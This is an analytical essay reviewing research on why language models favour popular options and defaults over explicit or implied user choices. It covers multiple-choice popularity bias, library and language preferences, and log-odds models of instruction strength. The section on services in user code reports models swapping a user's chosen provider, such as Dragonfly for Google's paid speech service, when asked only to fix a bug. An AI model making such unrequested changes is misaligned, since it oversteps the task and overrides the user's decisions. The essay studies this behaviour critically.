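In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (August 2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested whether models pick famous wrong answers over obscure correct ones. They took 12,210 questions from four existing collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, ranging from famous to obscure. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views between 2015 and 2024, scaled so that the most viewed option in each question scores 1. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois (1.00) over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici (0.356).

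Each question has several versions with the same correct answer and different wrong ones. In the baseline, the three wrong options are chosen at random. In the popular-distractor version, all three are more popular than the correct answer. In the reverse control, all three are less popular, although questions without enough obscure candidates keep their baseline options. Two more versions mix levels of popularity, and in the last one the correct choice is "None of the above".

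Abdallah and colleagues ran 22 open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and took the letter (A, B, C or D) that each model rated most probable. Two of their measures are

$$\text{PopGap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Pop}(\hat{o}) - \text{Pop}(o^*)\right], \qquad \text{HPSR} = P\left(\text{rank}(\hat{o}) \le 2\right)$$

where $\hat{o}$ is the option the model selected, $o^*$ is the correct one, and rank 1 is the most popular of the four. The Popularity Gap is positive if the model's selections are on average more popular than the correct answers. The High-Popularity Selection Rate is how often the model picks one of the two most popular options, which would be 50 per cent by chance. They also report the rank correlation between being correct and choosing something popular. It runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean that popular selections tend to be wrong.

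The table gives averages over all models and collections. Its last column shows accuracy after a correction that Abdallah and colleagues call PopDebias.

| Wrong options | Accuracy (%) | High-Popularity Selection Rate (%) | Correlation | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.4 | −0.29 | 49.6 |
| All more popular | 43.8 | 53.6 | −0.88 | 75.8 |
| All less popular | 43.3 | 55.9 | 0.19 | 45.8 |

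When every wrong option is more popular than the correct one, every mistake means choosing a more popular option, whatever caused it. A model that guessed blindly would also have a strongly negative correlation and a positive Popularity Gap, so the correlation of −0.88 does not by itself show the strong bias that Abdallah and colleagues infer from it. For four models on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps to answer, the gap in this version was between 0.35 and 0.50, but the researchers give no figure for guessing to compare it with.

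The published selection rate may also count nearly every wrong answer as popular. On one collection, Falcon-7B answered 27.4 per cent of the popular-distractor questions correctly, about as well as guessing, and its selection rate was 70.3 per cent. That leaves 2.3 per cent for the least popular of the three wrong options, which a guessing model should pick about a quarter of the time. Other models show the same pattern, and overcounting seems a more likely explanation than even the weakest models almost never choosing that option.

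Accuracy is a fairer test, and on average it barely changed. If these models were strongly biased towards popular options, famous wrong options should have caused more mistakes than random ones. Abdallah and colleagues argue that a famous option can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. This could hide a real bias, but then we can't tell from the averages how strong it is.

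To test whether the models simply lacked the knowledge, five of them first answered the MuSiQue questions without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they later chose the correct option only 52 per cent of the time against popular distractors. This shows that a model can know an answer and still choose another, but not that popularity was the reason, because there is no matching figure for random distractors. Also, 29 per cent of the mistakes in the popular-distractor version were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse control. Since average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, there must have been about as many questions that models answered correctly with popular distractors but incorrectly in the reverse control.

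Better evidence comes from a smaller test of stronger models on the 874 MuSiQue questions. Accuracy fell from 65.1 per cent with random distractors to 58.7 with popular ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8 to 55.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1 to 64.5 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. In the reverse control, accuracy rose by about two points for the first two models. These models know more of the answers, so popular distractors may have more chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

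The "None of the above" version also suggests a modest attraction to popular answers. It includes one very popular wrong answer and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular one 34 per cent of the time and "None of the above" 11 per cent, which leaves about 27 per cent for each obscure answer, some 7 points behind the popular one. Models' avoidance of "None of the above" is a much larger effect.

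PopDebias treats a model's probability for an option as a mixture of popularity and genuine belief, and tries to remove the first. It multiplies the probability of each option by a weight:

$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}(o_i)}{\max_j \text{Pop}(o_j)}$$

A small statistical model estimates $b$, the language model's bias on that question, from clues such as the popularity and probability of the language model's first choice. It is trained on a tenth of the questions, with their correct answers. In an example from the study, a language model gives a famous wrong option a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.20. With $b = 0.732$, the weights are 0.268 and 0.722, so the products are 0.107 and 0.144, and the correct option ranks first. A final step moves all the probabilities closer together, which lowers the language model's confidence without changing the order of the options.

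The correction raised accuracy by 31.9 points against popular distractors, and by up to 54.1 points for a single model. But in that test the correct answer is always the least popular option, so choosing the least popular option every time, without reading the question, would score 100 per cent. The gain of 7.2 points with random distractors is a better guide to ordinary use, though it may still be too high because correct answers in these collections tend to be obscure.

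Changing the prompt had much less effect. When Abdallah and colleagues warned four models that popular options might be wrong, accuracy against popular distractors changed by −4.2 to +2.8 points. Asking for step-by-step thinking changed it by −4.3 to +3.8 points. Giving Llama-3-8B five or ten solved examples added one or two points. A method designed to stop models favouring a particular answer letter had almost no effect, as expected if the letter is not the problem.

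### Counting names in the training data

Page views measure what people look up, but a model's biases should depend more on the text it was trained on. Checking directly whether page views reflect that text would require the training data. Abdallah and colleagues checked indirectly by comparing page views with the probability each model assigns to a name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across the 22 models.

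In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt used the open OLMo models, whose developers release all the training text. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens and counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products occur. For each of these five types, they drew 5,000 entries at random from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 200 with the lowest counts ("sparse") and the 200 with the highest ("popular"), for a total of 2,000.

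They then asked two OLMo models about popularity in two ways. In the direct method, a model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000. In the comparison method, it chose which of two entities was more popular. They converted these pairwise answers into scores using a formula of the kind used for reward models in RLHF. The table shows how well each signal's ranking matched the ranking by exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

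| Signal compared with exposure | All 2,000 | Popular | Sparse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| 7-billion model, direct | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.235 |
| 7-billion model, comparison | 0.737 | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| 32-billion model, direct | 0.753 | 0.358 | 0.243 |
| 32-billion model, comparison | 0.795 | 0.509 | 0.308 |

The values in the first column are high mainly because the sample combines the two ends of the frequency range and leaves out the middle. A signal that always ranked popular entities above sparse ones, but ordered the entities within each group at random, would have a rank correlation of about 0.75 over the whole sample, close to most of the values in that column. The high values therefore show that page views and models can separate the very common from the very rare. Within each group, where exposure differs less, the match is much weaker.

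Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia page views. The table can't support this, because it compares every signal with exposure but doesn't compare the models' judgements with page views. The judgements might match page views just as well. Separating the two influences would require that comparison, preferably with entities that are common in the training text but rarely looked up, or the reverse.

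Page views are almost useless for predicting which of two rare names occurs more often in the training data, and the larger model's comparisons are somewhat better. This matters for research on overrides because an unusual request usually names something rare. Page views can separate a famous option from an obscure one, but researchers who rank obscure options against each other should count them in a training corpus if they can. The study covers only what models say about popularity, and does not test whether exposure determines what they choose or whether they follow an instruction to choose something else.

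### A measure for overrides

None of these measures was designed for explicit constraints, but parts of them fit together. The Instruction-Following Failure Rate contributes the idea of counting only cases in which the model has shown that it can do the task. The Popularity Gap compares what the model selected with what it should have selected, and the log popularity difference makes that comparison stable for very uneven data. The following measure is a new combination, assembled here from these existing ones:

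$$G = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} \log_{10} \frac{s(d_j)}{s(r_j)}$$

$F$ is the set of failures on requests that the model can meet, $r_j$ is the option the user requested in case $j$, and $d_j$ is the option the model delivered. A value of 1 means that the delivered option is typically ten times as popular as the requested one, 0 means no difference in popularity, and a negative value means that the model tended to deliver a less popular option than the one requested.

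Suppose a model has shown that it can use all five libraries in the catalogue above, but delivers the wrong one on five requests. Three developers ask for D and get A, one asks for B and gets A, and one asks for D and gets E. The five logarithms are 1, 1, 1, 0.48 and −0.18. Their mean, $G$, is 0.66, so the delivered library is typically about 4.6 times as popular as the requested one.

Some of this would happen by chance, since most alternatives to a rare library are more popular than it is. This means $G$ would tend to rise as requests get rarer even if popularity had no influence on the model. The correction is to compare $G$ with the value it would have if the model had chosen at random among the other four libraries each time. For these five requests that value is 0.26, or about 1.8 times as popular. The model's failures therefore lean towards popular libraries about 2.5 times as strongly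 as random errors would.

Researchers have to report $G$ alongside the failure rate, because $G$ doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that ignores two requests in a thousand could have a higher $G$ than one that ignores half of them. $G$ also depends on whether $s$ counts downloads or mentions in training text. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to either leave out options with a count of zero or add a small constant to every count.

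A high $G$ doesn't prove that the failures were overrides. Researchers still need to check that the model registered the constraint and that the option it produced was its default, which may not be the most popular option.

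## What models choose when the choice is left to them

Researchers can find a model's programming defaults by giving it a task that names no library, language or service and counting which ones it uses.

### Libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder. The final version came out in July 2026, but all eight models date from between November 2022 and November 2024, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

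The library experiment used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions. None of the task descriptions named a library used in that task's reference solution. The prompt required the model to use at least one external library (one that doesn't come with Python), and each model answered three times.

All eight models relied most on the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. For 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use NumPy, at least one of the models' 24 answers did. Individual models used it on between 76 and 165 of these tasks. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, but some of these answers imported a large numerical library for simple arithmetic.

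Twist and colleagues tested two of the models to see whether the demand for an external library had inflated the numbers, and found that dropping it made little difference. External libraries became notably rarer only when the prompt said to use the standard library "unless strictly necessary", and even then the models that imported any chose the same familiar few. Those imports are not clear overrides, because the wording let the model judge what was necessary.

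Twist and colleagues also find it telling that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. But the reference solutions use only 34, so the tasks may explain the narrow range. Their comparisons of rival libraries are better evidence. The models used pandas in 58 per cent of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. When the models had to start a web server project, 88 per cent of answers used Flask and 9 per cent used the newer FastAPI. On GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like, Polars and FastAPI were gaining stars much faster than pandas and Flask.

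Star growth measures a library's current popularity, while training text includes code written over many years. Pandas dates from 2010 and Polars from 2020, so the training text probably contained far more pandas code, whatever developers preferred by 2024. A model's defaults can therefore be out of date even if they match its training data exactly.

### Programming languages

To see which programming languages models choose, Twist and colleagues gave them tasks from six collections, after removing any tasks that mentioned a language. Each model used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of the tasks. The exception was a collection built from comments in Java programs, where the two Claude models used Java for more than half of the tasks, although the prompt never mentioned it. A model's default thus depends on the wording and subject of the request, so researchers have to measure it on the task they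 are studying.

A second test used five larger projects for which Twist and colleagues considered Python a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform and a web server for many simultaneous users. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. No answer used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

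Some of these choices are defensible. One prompt was for "a modern cross-platform application with a graphical user interface" and included no speed requirement. A request for initial code can also mean a quick prototype, for which Python is well suited. Python is harder to defend for the trading platform, because that prompt specified low latency, meaning very short delays.

The results can also shift between runs. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote a library for parallel processing in C++ all 100 times. Twist and colleagues later varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The model then used Python for the same project in 56 to 69 per cent of answers at every temperature, even though the range they tested included the original setting. Researchers comparing a model's default with its response to an instruction should therefore collect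 both at the same time and with the same settings.

Twist and colleagues suspect that the models chose Python so often because their developers favoured it when assembling the training data or in later training. They point out that Python became the language with the most GitHub contributors only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. Alternatively, Python's overall share of the code may matter less than its share of code that follows similar requests. If people who write tutorials and answer questions mostly use Python, a short request for "a solution, with an explanation" would lead to Python more often than its share of GitHub suggests. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the developers have not released their training data.

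### What models recommend and what they use

A model may use Python because it rates Python highly. To check, Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for each project, and compared the rankings with the languages it used in its code. The table shows the results for the trading platform, which were among the most one-sided of the five projects.

| Model | Recommended first | Used most | Share of answers |
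|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | C++ | Python | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | C++ | Python | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | C++ | Java | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | C++ | Python | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rust | Python | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | C++ | Python | 100% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | C++ | Python | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | C++ | Python | 53% |

Across all five projects, the language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 combinations.

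Twist and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of languages and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $T_1$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and $T_2$ is the number tied only in the second. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

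They found no statistically significant correlation for any language project, but the test could hardly have produced one. Suppose a model recommends twelve languages and then uses its first choice all 100 times. The other eleven tie for last place in the usage ranking, so $C$ is 11, $D$ is 0 and $T_2$ is 55. The correlation is only 0.41, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level, even though the model followed its own top recommendation every time. The count of 7 in 40 is much better evidence of inconsistency.

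A likely explanation is that the two requests resemble different kinds of training text. A request to list the best languages for a trading platform resembles articles that compare languages, many of which recommend C++, while a request for code resembles questions and exercises whose answers are usually in Python. Whatever the cause, asking a model which language it would use is a poor way to find out which one it uses by default.

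The gap narrowed when the prompt told the model to consider the choice of language. Twist and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt with two of the models: think step by step about the language, double-check the choice, or first list the best languages and use the list to decide. The most-used language matched the top recommendation in 3 of 10 combinations without these additions and in 23 of 30 with them. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini always used Python with the original prompt, but always used C++ when it had to list the best languages first. Once the list is part of the text, the model predicts code that follows a recommendation of C++, and such code is usually in C++.

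Newer models still sometimes favour Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) tested five recent models as coding agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found that the agents sometimes avoided an unfamiliar language by writing a prototype in Python first. Library choices may be becoming more varied. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries than the models in their own tests. Unlike a short prompt, an existing project contains code that points to other choices.

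### Services in the user's own code

A model may replace the user's choice even when it is already in the code. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them was building a voice control program with Dragonfly, an open-source speech framework, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug caused by a few missing lines. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5 restored the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

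Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in 30 scenarios that call for an outside service or library, such as sending email, processing payments or translating text. In the first part, the models wrote code from scratch, and one provider usually dominated. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google in 98.6 per cent of its answers. The prompts asked for "open-source services", but the researchers counted every provider, including sellers of paid services, so the figures don't show whether the models met that condition.

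Market share only partly explains these defaults. Amazon had 32 per cent of the cloud market and Microsoft 23 per cent, but in code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon more than 30 per cent of the time and Microsoft only 2 per cent. Microsoft's customers may publish less code that a model could learn from. Zhang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

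In the second part, the prompt included a program that already used a particular provider. The models had to debug the program, translate it from Python into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove code that had no effect. They replaced the provider in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0 per cent. The rate ranged from 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacements were most common in translation and debugging, where models often restructure the program. When they only had to add tests or features, the rate was 0.3 per cent.

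The 2 per cent figure doesn't measure how often models override an instruction in favour of a default, because many of the replacements don't seem to have followed one. The providers that models switched to did not correlate significantly with the ones they used when writing from scratch. Google, the most common replacement, accounted for only 14.9 per cent. In data visualisation, which had the highest replacement rate at 12.1 per cent, models sometimes replaced a paid service with a simpler free library. In translations into Java, Apache and Spring were nearly as common as Google, probably because so many Java programs use them.

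A replacement can be hard to judge. In one case, a program used IBM's translation service but lacked the line that passed on the login details. Asked to debug it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a new program that used Google's translation and speech services. There was some reason to add speech recognition, because the prompt described an application that "listens to user input" and the user's program accepted typed text, but nothing in the prompt justified dropping IBM's translator.

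### Is existing code a constraint?

A user who submits a program built on Dragonfly has not explicitly told the model to use Dragonfly, so replacing the service is not an override by the definition used here. But the user hasn't left the choice open either. The program reflects a decision to use Dragonfly, and a request to fix a bug normally implies that everything unrelated to the bug should stay as it is. OpenAI's Model Spec holds that a model's own assumptions should not override implicit instructions or explicit ones.

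How much existing code implies about what the user wants depends on the task. A request to remove useless code does not permit the model to change a working service. Translating a program from Python into Java requires replacing some libraries, but not the services in Zhang and colleagues' programs, which they had checked also worked with Java. A user who asks the model to modernise an old program might even welcome a new provider. The user also may not have chosen the existing service deliberately, for example if they copied the code from a tutorial.

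Even so, keeping the provider is usually safer, because the reasons for choosing it are often not in the code. The researcher could use the speech engines behind Dragonfly for free through an arrangement at work, which no model could have inferred. Users may also miss the change. When 50 people with research or development experience reviewed answers with replaced providers, 87 per cent of votes rated the answers acceptable. Some may have noticed the replacement and not minded, but when the researchers pointed it out in the Dragonfly case, 66 per cent of participants called it unnecessary.

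Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt could prevent replacements. They used a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that had triggered replacements before, so the replacement rates are far above 2 per cent. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers with a replaced provider |
|---|---:|
| None | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
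| Debiasing prompt from earlier research | 41.3% |
| Be fair and objective | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
| Use this particular service, by name | 10.0% |

Naming the service worked best, and it lowered the rate for every model. This suggests that models often don't treat existing code as a requirement, but do respond when the user states the requirement explicitly. Asking for fairness made things worse, perhaps because models took it to mean treating all providers equally, including the one the user had already chosen.

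The remaining 10 per cent are the closest this study comes to overrides, since the prompt now named the service to keep. The rate ranged from 3.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 15.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. It would be much lower in ordinary use because of how the researchers picked the prompts. They also don't report whether the models could write working code for each service, or whether the replacement service was the model's default for that task.

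### Familiar style and running speed

Defaults also include habits of style. Programmers call code idiomatic if it looks like what experienced users of the language usually write. Idiomatic code is often easier to read but not always faster. In Python, for instance, a compact built-in expression can take longer than the plain loop it replaces.

*Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* (Kotzbauer, 2026) tested ten models on 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets covering 16 families of idioms. In each pair, the idiomatic version was at least 5 per cent slower. The models had to predict which version would run faster and state how confident they were. The best model was right 79.3 per cent of the time. Every model scored near zero on at least one family while reporting high confidence, though the weak families differed between models.

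Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so a score near zero means the model consistently judged the slower, conventional version to be the faster one. Models from different developers probably learned from much of the same public code, so the differences between them suggest that how common each idiom is in that code is not the only cause.

Kotzbauer also trained a simple statistical classifier on 16 features of the snippets' syntax, and it reached 92.4 per cent. This comparison is of limited use because the faster version is always the unidiomatic one, so a program could get every pair right by recognising idioms, without estimating speed. Testing pairs in which the idiomatic version is faster would show whether models favour idioms in general or just misjudge certain ones.

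When a user asks for the fastest version of some code and the model mistakenly rates a slower one as faster, the model fails to carry out the instruction but doesn't override it. The user still gets conventional code that breaks a stated requirement, and the model's confidence makes the problem harder to spot. A constraint such as "use Fortran" doesn't carry this risk, because the model can check compliance from the code itself.

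### The case for popular defaults

When the user expresses no preference, there are good reasons to choose something popular. Twist and colleagues argue that widely used, well-maintained libraries tend to produce more reliable code, and that Python is easy for beginners to read. Standard choices also make it easier to combine programs and reproduce results. Someone who has trouble using a popular library can find documentation and answers from people who had the same problem, and a colleague who takes over the program is more likely to know the library. The model has probably also seen more correct examples of how to use it.

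These advantages go mostly to the individual user, while some of the disadvantages affect everyone else. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) warns of a cycle in which language models support popular programming languages better because they are common in the training data, and this support reduces the diversity of languages people use. Popular items in recommender systems benefit from a similar cycle. A better new library may struggle to gain users if models keep writing code with the old one. This is a reason for developers to check whether defaults have fallen behind current practice, though it doesn't mean a model should give a beginner an obscure library for the sake of diversity.

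This argument for the default no longer applies once the user has named an alternative. Even if 95 per cent of people who ask for a script would be happy with Python, that figure is almost no guide to what someone who asks for Fortran wants, because most people who want Python don't ask for Fortran.

Some of Python's practical advantages can reverse. If the rest of a laboratory's code is in Fortran, a Fortran script will work most easily with that code, and colleagues will be able to maintain it. Python's larger community is still an advantage, but the user may already have considered it, or may have no choice because an employer or a course requires Fortran.

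The strongest remaining argument for the default is that the model may write better Python than Fortran. That justifies warning the user that the Fortran script needs more testing, but it doesn't justify switching to Python, because the user may be able to repair a flawed Fortran script easily and may have no use for even a perfect Python one.

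## Why a familiar answer can outweigh an instruction

Once a user has asked for Fortran, Python's popularity is no longer a good reason to write Python. A model may still write it if the request changes the model's predictions too little. This explanation has three premises:

1. Training gives the usual answer a high prior, which is its probability given the task alone.
2. An instruction raises the probability of the requested answer by a limited amount.
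3. If the prior is strong enough, the usual answer is still more probable after that increase.

Most of the doubt is about how limited the effect of an instruction really is.

### A log-odds model

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that, for a certain task, a model would write Fortran 2 per cent of the time and Python 98 per cent of the time. The odds of Fortran are 2 to 98, so its log-odds are −3.89. In the simplest model of an instruction, "use Fortran" adds a fixed amount $s$, the instruction's strength:

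$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + s$$

Here $p$ is the prior of the requested option and $c$ is the compliance rate. With $s = 3$, the log-odds rise to −0.89, a compliance rate of 29 per cent. With $s = 6$, they rise to 2.11, or 89 per cent. The table also includes a weaker and a stronger default.

| Prior of the requested option | Compliance with $s = 3$ | Compliance with $s = 6$ |
|---|---:|---:|
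| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the model treats the instruction as evidence about which text comes next. In that case $e^s$ is how many times more often the instruction precedes Fortran than Python in comparable text. An $s$ of 3 means about 20 times as often, and an $s$ of 6 means about 400 times. Hardly anyone writes "use Fortran" above a Python program, so the true ratio is probably far higher than 400. A model that had learned it accurately would almost always comply, but a model has to estimate the ratio from examples, and there are few examples of an unusual instruction.

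This formula simplifies by treating a whole program as a single choice between two options. A model actually chooses thousands of tokens, and a first line in Fortran makes a second one much more likely. The formula also predicts nothing unless $s$ stays roughly the same when the prior changes, because some value of $s$ will fit any single pair of $p$ and $c$. It would be wrong if a model that registered the request complied equally often whether the default was weak or strong.

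### How strong defaults are

There is good evidence for the first premise. The models that Twist and colleagues tested used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of most kinds of task, or log-odds of 2.2 to 3.5 in Python's favour. Other defaults are much stronger. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts asked a model to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 per cent of the answers were the same option. On some prompts the gap in log-probability was above 14, or odds of more than a million to one.

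A gap of that size also casts doubt on the second premise. If instructions never added more than 6 to the log-odds, a model with such a default would almost never name a different option, even when the user asked for that option by name. This is hard to believe of a modern assistant, so either an instruction can add far more than 6, or a direct request replaces the prior instead of being weighed against it.

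A high prior can also come from training after pretraining. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno on an open model that kept writing stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A few thousand examples late in training can therefore create a default that has little to do with what is popular in the world.

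### How far an instruction can shift the odds

Some instructions do overcome a very strong prior. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as another, then measured how it would complete a sentence. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and gave it "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction on average raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18 to 2 per cent. Even if the 0 was rounded down from half a per cent, the log-odds between the two words moved by roughly 7.

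Only part of that shift came from following the instruction. In a smaller test, one version of the instruction told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. The model should therefore still have written "mouse", but the pattern of results was much the same. Simply mentioning a word in the prompt probably makes the model more likely to use it.

Goworek and Dubossarsky found that inserting one sentence that used "mouse" in its normal sense, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", could undo the redefinition and make the model prefer "mouse" again. Without the redefinition, inserted sentences had almost no effect. This difference does not rule out simple addition, in which a sentence shifts the log-odds by the same amount with or without the redefinition, because the researchers measured changes in probability. Without the redefinition, the probability of "letter"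 is already about 0 per cent, so even a large fall in its log-odds would barely change it. Settling the matter would require comparing log-odds in all the conditions.

The model may also have taken the inserted sentence as a sign that the redefinition no longer applied, which would be a misreading rather than an override. In either case, the result suggests that a user who asks for an unusual convention and then pastes in conventional code may weaken the request. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a related finding by Camassa and Shiller that repeated examples contradicting an instruction can lead models to follow the examples instead.

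In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which instruction language models follow when two contradict each other. They combined 100 writing tasks with six conflicts, such as English against French or all capitals against all lower case. They put one instruction in the system message, where developers set the rules for an application, and the other in the user's message. The system message was supposed to take priority. Six models from 2024 followed a single instruction 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed the one with priority in only 10 to 46 per cent of responses, depending on the model.

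Geng and colleagues also put both constraints into the user's message with no stated priority, and measured each model's bias as

$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of responses that satisfy each constraint. If a model writes in lower case 60 times in 100 and in capitals 20 times, the bias is 0.5, or odds of 3 to 1. Many biases were stronger than that. All six models favoured lower case over capitals, at least ten sentences over fewer than five, and leaving out two specified words over including them.

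Geng and colleagues suggest that models prefer lower case because most training text is in lower case. A similar explanation works for the words "awesome" and "need", since few texts would contain both unless someone had asked for them. It works less well for length, because Qwen-7B strongly preferred answers of under 50 words and Llama-8B answers of over 300, although the two models probably learned from much of the same public text. The study also didn't measure what the models wrote with no constraint at all, so it can't show that they favoured whichever instruction was closer to their default. And because no response could satisfy both instructions, failing to follow one of them doesn't count as overriding it. The results do show that models can follow one instruction much more often than another that is equally plain.

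How often a model follows an instruction also depends on how the instruction is presented. When Geng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message, GPT-4o followed the system message's constraint 63.8 per cent of the time on the simpler prompts, up from 47.0 per cent. Attributing a constraint to a majority, such as 90 per cent of surveyed experts, was even more effective. Among responses that satisfied exactly one constraint, GPT-4o-mini followed the majority's 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for a constraint in the system message. In the log-odds model, the same request can therefore have different values of $s$ depending on its wording.

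*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes attempts to make models simulate fair coin flips. Changing the prompt altered the models' bias but did not reliably remove it. This only weakly supports the second premise, because producing exactly even odds is harder than choosing one option on request.

### Added evidence or a switch

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) comes closest to testing the log-odds model directly. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model answered each question 16 times under this ban. It used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of answers when the word's probability without the ban (the prior) was below 20 per cent, and in 44 per cent when the prior was at least 80 per cent.

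If the ban had no effect, the model would use the word exactly as often as the prior implies, and the rise would be even steeper. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that strong defaults resist instructions. A better test is to compare the results with each theory's predictions, as the table does. In the first theory, the ban always subtracts the same amount from the log-odds. In the second, it acts as a switch that works perfectly in a fixed share of cases and does nothing in the rest. Both predictions are set to match the second row. They use the midpoint of each range, except in the last row, where they use the average prior of about 93 per cent.

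| Prior of the forbidden word | Answers that used it | Prediction with constant $s$ | Prediction with a switch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20–40% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| 40–60% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% | 39% | 30% |
| 80–100% | 44% | 78% | 40% |

Neither prediction fits the third row well, but the switch is closer throughout. The log-odds model with a constant $s$ greatly overstates how often the strongest defaults override the instruction. If $s$ varied a lot between questions, the curve would be flatter and the model would fit better, but the prior would then be a weaker predictor of the result on any one question.

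Rana's other measurements also suggest that the ban either takes effect or doesn't. Among questions with a prior of at least 80 per cent, it lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points where the model's most probable answer complied, and by only 19 points where it didn't. Rana defines a failure as an answer that contains the word, which requires the word's probability to stay high, so some of this gap is built in. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if the instruction had the same strength every time.

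Forbidding the default differs from requesting an alternative because a ban has to name the unwanted word. In Rana's experiment, naming the word raised its probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. The sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" carries the same risk, because it names the familiar puzzle. "Use Fortran" names the requested option, so any effect of mentioning a word should help. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model and one-word answers.

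### Competition inside the network

Ortu, Jin and colleagues also looked for this competition inside two early models, GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B, in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). They gave the models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether they continued with the memorised "Apple" or with "Google" from the prompt. Familiarity alone doesn't make a model give the memorised answer, since GPT-2 followed the prompt in 96 per cent of cases and Pythia-6.9B in about 70 per cent.

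The balance between the two answers depended on very few components. Attention is the part of a network that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Ortu and colleagues multiplied two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values by five, which raised the share of memorised answers from 4 to 50 per cent. Those components worked mainly by suppressing "Google", the answer given in the prompt, rather than by promoting "Apple", the memorised one.

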